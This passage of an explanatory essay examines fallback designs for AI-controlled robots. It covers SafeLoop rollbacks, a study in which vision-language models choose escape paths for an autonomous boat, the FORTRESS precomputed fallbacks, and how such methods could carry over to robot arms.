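| Retry until the task is finished or harm occurs | 90.9% | 9.1% |

The figures optimistically assume that each attempt is independent. *Body and Soul* estimates that 43 percent of the VLA failures it examined involved a wrong decision, such as reaching for the wrong object or losing track of the steps. Moving the arm back doesn't correct a misunderstood task. Lou and colleagues acknowledge that such failures may repeat and that a retreat can't undo permanent changes. A few retries are reasonable when the robot is stacking plastic cups, but the first alarm should end the task when it is carrying a full kettle.

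SafeLoop limits the number of rollbacks, but the paper describes no final fallback for when the limit is reached. SafeLoop also rejects a rollback if it finds no valid waypoint or no clear path. The VLA then apparently continues, even though the controller has just detected enough danger to trigger a retreat. By contrast, a car that couldn't reach the shoulder would still brake in its lane.

A manufacturer could add the missing end state. After the last permitted retry, or as soon as a retreat is impossible, the robot would turn any open container upright, set down its load, move its arm clear of people and wait for someone to restart it. Tsai and colleagues call this kind of result "safe noncompletion", an unfinished task that ends in a stable state without harm. As with the pan of hot oil, this works only if the robot has determined in advance that it can still reach that state. *Learning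 Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) examines the same problem for emergency stops, namely which states still allow a given stop to bring a humanoid to a minimal risk condition.

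## Letting a vision-language model choose the fallback: tests on a boat

SafeLoop decides when to retreat by predicting drops and collisions, which a program can identify from forces and positions. Other hazards depend on what an object means. A radar detects a buoy with a blue and white flag as a small obstacle, but a sailor knows the flag means that divers may be underwater nearby. Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested whether a vision-language model can use such knowledge to choose a fallback for an autonomous boat in *Foundation models on the bridge*.

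### Why a boat can't always stay put

The simplest fallback for a boat is station-keeping, in which the thrusters hold it in place. This is a poor choice if the dock beside it is on fire. A remote operator can steer the boat away, but not immediately, so the boat needs something sensible to do in the meantime. Christensen and colleagues cite experiments on inland vessels that suggest takeover takes more than 20 seconds, and a survey on merchant ships that suggests it takes minutes.

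The researchers worked from a 2024 draft of an International Maritime Organization (IMO) safety code. Under the draft, a ship that leaves its operational envelope must enter a predefined fallback state and notify the operator, who must be able to take control immediately. The ship may not change its voyage plan without approval. IMO adopted the code in May 2026, and it took effect for cargo ships on July 1 as a voluntary code, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). The ship's master keeps overall responsibility even when not on board. IMO expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, according to MarineLink's *IMO Outlines Plans for Binding Rules for Autonomous Ships*.

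### From an alert to a numbered picture

The test vessel was a five-meter electric research boat with a forward-facing camera. After an alert, the system takes a single image, and a segmentation network marks each pixel as water or not water. From this *water mask*, the software calculates a clearance map:

D(u) = the smallest distance, in pixels, from pixel u to any pixel that is not water

A program then generates short, straight paths from the bow. It keeps a path only if every visible point lies on water and has a clearance of at least 40 pixels. It selects up to 15 well-spaced paths from those that remain and draws them on the image with numbers. Number 0 stands for station-keeping.

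The vision-language model receives this image and a short instruction. It returns a number, with brief notes on what the image shows, why that matters and what the boat should do. The boat then holds its position or follows the chosen path at one knot, about half a meter per second, until the operator takes over or the alert ends. The boat doesn't query the model again. If the response is unreadable or never arrives, or if no path passes the screening, the boat holds its position.

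The screening is weakest close to the boat, where 40 pixels correspond to the shortest real distance. The software also counts a narrow strip at the bottom of the image as water so that the paths connect to the hull. It could therefore miss a swimmer directly in front of the bow, much as the Cruise car's software could not track the pedestrian in San Francisco who was too close to its bumper. Christensen and colleagues expect a commercial system to replace or supplement the mask with sensors that measure distance.

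The operator can intervene with a joystick at any time. The software mixes the two commands:

combined command = (1 − α) × boat's command + (0.5 + 0.5α) × joystick command

When the operator moves the joystick, α rises gradually from 0 to 1, so the joystick has an immediate effect but takes time to override the boat's own command. If the operator's command is equal and opposite to the boat's, the boat's command is stronger until α reaches one third. The researchers call this an immediate override, which overstates how quickly the operator takes control. A short transition would make the difference harmless at one knot, but a faster machine should drop its own command as soon as a person opposes it.

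### What the models chose

The researchers used 40 harbor scenes, ten for each of four hazards. The diver flags and the people in the water were real, while an image model added the fires and warning signs to real photographs. The researchers tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in 21 configurations, many of which differed only in how much the model reasoned. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

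At least 11 people rated the options in each scene. An option counted as acceptable if at least 60 percent of them accepted it, and up to three options per scene counted as best. Each model answered three times, and the majority decided. The table compares the best configuration, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort, with two rules that ignore the hazard:

| Acceptable choices | GPT-5, low effort | Always keep station | Always take the rightmost path |
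|---|---|---|---|
| Fire (10 scenes) | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Diver flag (10) | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Person in the water (10) | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| Warning sign (10) | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| **All scenes (40)** | **27** | **18** | **20** |
| **Best choices, all scenes (40)** | **19** | **15** | **5** |

Christensen and colleagues conclude that the model agrees with people more often than the simple rules do. That is true of the totals, but always going right did better than the model for diver flags and people in the water, the two hazards with real images. The 95 percent intervals for acceptable choices also overlap, running from 52 to 80 percent for GPT-5 and from 35 to 65 percent for always going right. The comparison also favors GPT-5 because the researchers picked it as the best of 21 configurations on these same scenes. Only six of the 21 made more acceptable choices than always going right.

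A combined rule that keeps station for fires and signs and goes right for flags and swimmers would also have made 27 acceptable choices, though only 13 best ones. This rule benefits from hindsight, and the right side may simply have been better in this harbor. Its result still suggests a smaller role for the model, which could name the hazard while developers decide in advance how the boat responds to each kind. The boat would then need a default for hazards nobody had listed.

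The models also had difficulty naming the hazard. The researchers scored each model's notes from 0 to 1, with half of the score for recognizing the hazard and a quarter each for explaining the danger and proposing a sensible action. GPT-5 with low effort averaged 0.97 for fires but 0.51 for diver flags. The same configuration also graded the notes, so the scores may be biased toward answers that resembled its own.

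Good notes didn't guarantee a good choice. GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 overall, close to the top score of 0.87, and took less than six seconds. But its choices did exactly as well as station-keeping for all four hazards, which suggests that it nearly always chose to keep the boat in place.

For the fire scenes, the researchers also simulated how far the boat would get from the flames. After 60 seconds, GPT-5's choices had increased the distance by 3.5 meters on average, whereas holding the current course had reduced it by 4.3 meters. In one scene the distance grew by 19.5 meters, while the average increase in the other nine was only about 1.7 meters. After 10 seconds, the boat was on average slightly closer to the fire than at the start, so the maneuver helps only if the operator needs much longer than 10 seconds to take over.

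### The trial on the water

In five runs with a diver flag on a buoy, the real boat received an alert, queried the model, followed the chosen path and then handed control to a person on shore. All five participants steered it safely to a dock, although three had never driven a boat. The runs showed that the parts work together on real hardware.

The researchers triggered the alerts by hand, so the trial doesn't show that the boat would have noticed the flag. It also can't show that the model's choice made anyone safer, because the researchers made no comparison runs in which the boat kept station.

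The model, GPT-5 with medium effort, took about 30 seconds to answer. The method assumes that the boat is at rest when the alert comes. At its normal speed of two knots, the boat would travel about 31 meters in that time, six times its own length, and pass the start of the paths the model was choosing between. An operator who needs 20 seconds to take over would also be faster than the model.

Several participants were unsure whether the boat was already acting or only making a suggestion. They also found the model's notes too long to read under pressure. A person who is wrong about who is steering may take over too late, so this fallback needs a very clear display.

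### May a similar model choose the fallback?

The boat normally follows waypoints with conventional software, so the vision-language model adds an ability the boat lacked. A VLA already has much of this ability because it is usually built on a vision-language model. If the VLA overlooks a hazard, a closely related model choosing the fallback may overlook it too.

The best reason to let a vision-language model choose the fallback is that few other components can recognize what a hazard means. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a more independent design by Musau and colleagues, in which a switching program calculates which states a robot could reach in the next moments and hands control to a separate safety controller if any are unsafe. But someone has to define the unsafe states, and a calculation of positions and speeds doesn't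 include what a flag indicates about the water around it.

A related model also has an easier task than the VLA. It makes one choice from a short list of options and can take several seconds, while the VLA has to keep producing movements. Many VLA failures, such as a missed grasp, don't involve misunderstanding the scene, so a related model may still judge those situations correctly.

However, the boat study contains evidence that the models share blind spots. Across all models, 63.7 percent of the answers about diver flags were in the lowest-scoring quarter of all answers, compared with 1.4 percent of the answers about fires. The best average score for flags was 0.62 for OpenAI's models, 0.45 for Google's and 0.13 for Anthropic's, so another company's model would not have provided a reliable second opinion. Christensen and colleagues suspect that the flag is rare in training data, and it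 was also small in the image. A second camera with a longer lens might provide a more independent check than a second model.

The boat's own alert may miss some hazards. GPT-4o describes each image in a sentence, and the software raises an alert if the sentence differs enough from descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes. In a separate test, the alert caught all ten artificial hazards, but the examples given, such as a burning dock and ice sheets, are hard to miss. In the main experiment, GPT-4o scored only 0.39 for diver flags. If it leaves the flag out of its description, the software may not raise an alert, and without one it doesn't query GPT-5.

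The alert also flagged about 4 percent of ordinary images. At the reported rate of one image every one to two seconds, that would mean a false alert every 25 to 50 seconds on average, although false alerts would probably cluster because consecutive images look alike.

The relevant quantity for a developer is the probability that both models fail:

P(both fail) = P(main model fails) × P(chooser fails | main model fails)

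Suppose a VLA misjudges one situation in 100, and the chooser is wrong in 10 percent of ordinary test scenes. If these errors were independent, both would fail in one situation in 1,000. But if the chooser is wrong in 60 percent of the situations that the VLA misjudges, both fail in six in 1,000. Developers therefore have to test the chooser on scenes where the VLA has failed, since a general benchmark would understate how often both fail.

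A related model can reasonably choose the fallback if separate components raise the alarm, draw up the options and carry out a default when the model doesn't answer. On the boat, separate components draw up the options and carry out the default, but the alarm depends on a model with some of the same weaknesses as the one choosing the fallback.

### What prescreened options prevent

The model can only choose a numbered path from the list, so it can't create a maneuver of its own. A poor answer may send the boat along the worst path on the list, but not into a quay that the mask has detected. The boat's low speed and the operator's joystick further limit the damage.

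The list still contained many bad options. Always following the screened path closest to the current heading was acceptable in only 5 of the 40 scenes. The mask removes paths that lead too close to visible obstacles, but it does not distinguish the water above a diver from any other water. Even GPT-5's choice was unacceptable in 13 scenes.

Developers can test this protection without the model by deliberately picking the worst option in each scene and checking whether the boat stays out of serious trouble until an operator takes over. If it does, the safety argument hardly depends on the model, which is used to improve on an already tolerable outcome. Otherwise, the screening has to become stricter.

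Stricter screening can also remove the best option. All the boat's paths lead forward, into the camera's view, so the boat can't back away from a fire straight ahead. Adding a rear camera would fix this more safely than loosening the screening.

### Preparing the answer in advance

In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) reduce the delay by running the slow model queries before anything goes wrong. Their system, FORTRESS, shares three authors with the boat study. During normal operation, a vision-language model marks possible fallback destinations in the camera image, such as empty flat roofs for a drone. A language model lists dangers to expect, such as people nearby or high temperatures, and FORTRESS stores both the destinations and the dangers.

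After an alarm, the system describes the objects around each point on a possible route. It then measures how close each description is to each danger, using a text embedding model, which turns phrases into lists of numbers. A point counts as unsafe if its description is closer to a danger than nearly all of the known safe descriptions are. A planner then looks for a route that avoids unsafe points and leads to a stored destination.

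On a real drone, FORTRESS took 5.8 seconds to find destinations and between 3.7 and 15.7 seconds to list dangers, depending on the model. The steps left to run during the emergency took about 1.3 seconds, compared with about 17 seconds for GPT-5 with low effort on the boat. In simulation, FORTRESS found a safe plan for landing on a roof in more than 90 percent of cases.

The researchers tested its recognition of hazards with data from a four-legged robot in a room under construction, where a person on a ladder was a hazard but a ladder alone was not. Accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe scenes, was 90 percent with the best of three embedding models and 66 percent with the worst. Asking a reasoning model directly was up to 87 percent accurate but took about three seconds per question instead of a hundredth of a second, so the main advantage of using embeddings on these data is speed.

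Stored answers can become outdated. A roof that was empty a minute ago may now have people on it, so FORTRESS checks its surroundings again when it plans, and in the simulated city it repeated this check along the way. FORTRESS also relies on people to write the general fallback strategies, and its drone got its position from a motion capture system.

Another approach is to keep several fallbacks available while the slow model runs. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (2024), the robot generally slows down after an alert so that every option is still feasible when the model responds. This would suit the boat, whose paths stay fixed to its position at the time of the alert.

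### Replacing the water mask for a robot arm

A boat moves on a flat surface, so a mask in the camera image is a workable substitute for a map. An arm moves through a volume, along with its elbow and whatever it is holding. Each part of the boat's method would need a different counterpart:

| On the boat | On a robot arm |
|---|---|
| Water mask | A three-dimensional map of free space, with hidden areas counted as occupied |
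| Clearance of 40 pixels | Clearance in centimeters around the whole arm and its load |
| Up to 15 short, straight paths | A few complete actions, such as lowering the load onto a particular surface |
| Station-keeping | Holding still, if the arm isn't pouring or touching anyone |
| Joystick on shore | A stop or release that someone at the table can reach |

If the robot treats hidden areas as occupied, it will avoid the child's hand behind the kettle, but it will also rule out many harmless movements. Depth cameras often miss clear glass, so the map would need a second source of data, such as touch.

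The options have to be complete actions because an arm that stops halfway may be in a worse position than when it started. One option could be a rollback along stored waypoints. Before an option goes on the list, a conventional planner should check that the arm can complete it without a collision, without tilting an open container, and without help from the VLA. A line drawn on an image doesn't show how high the arm will pass, so the model would also need a short description or a second view.

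Suppose the robot is holding a hot pan and can reach three free, flat surfaces: a wooden board, a closed laptop and a plastic tray. The planner can check that the pan fits on all three. Choosing the board requires knowing what the objects are, and a vision-language model could help with that. If the model chooses the laptop, the pan will ruin it but probably won't burn anyone, provided that the screening has already ruled out every surface within a person's reach.

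The robot can wait 17 seconds for an answer about the pan, but not when it is already pouring from a jug. A fixed program should turn the jug upright, and the model should choose only where to set it down afterward. Developers could also borrow from FORTRESS and have the model label the surfaces before the robot lifts anything. After a failure, the robot would only need to check that the board is still free.
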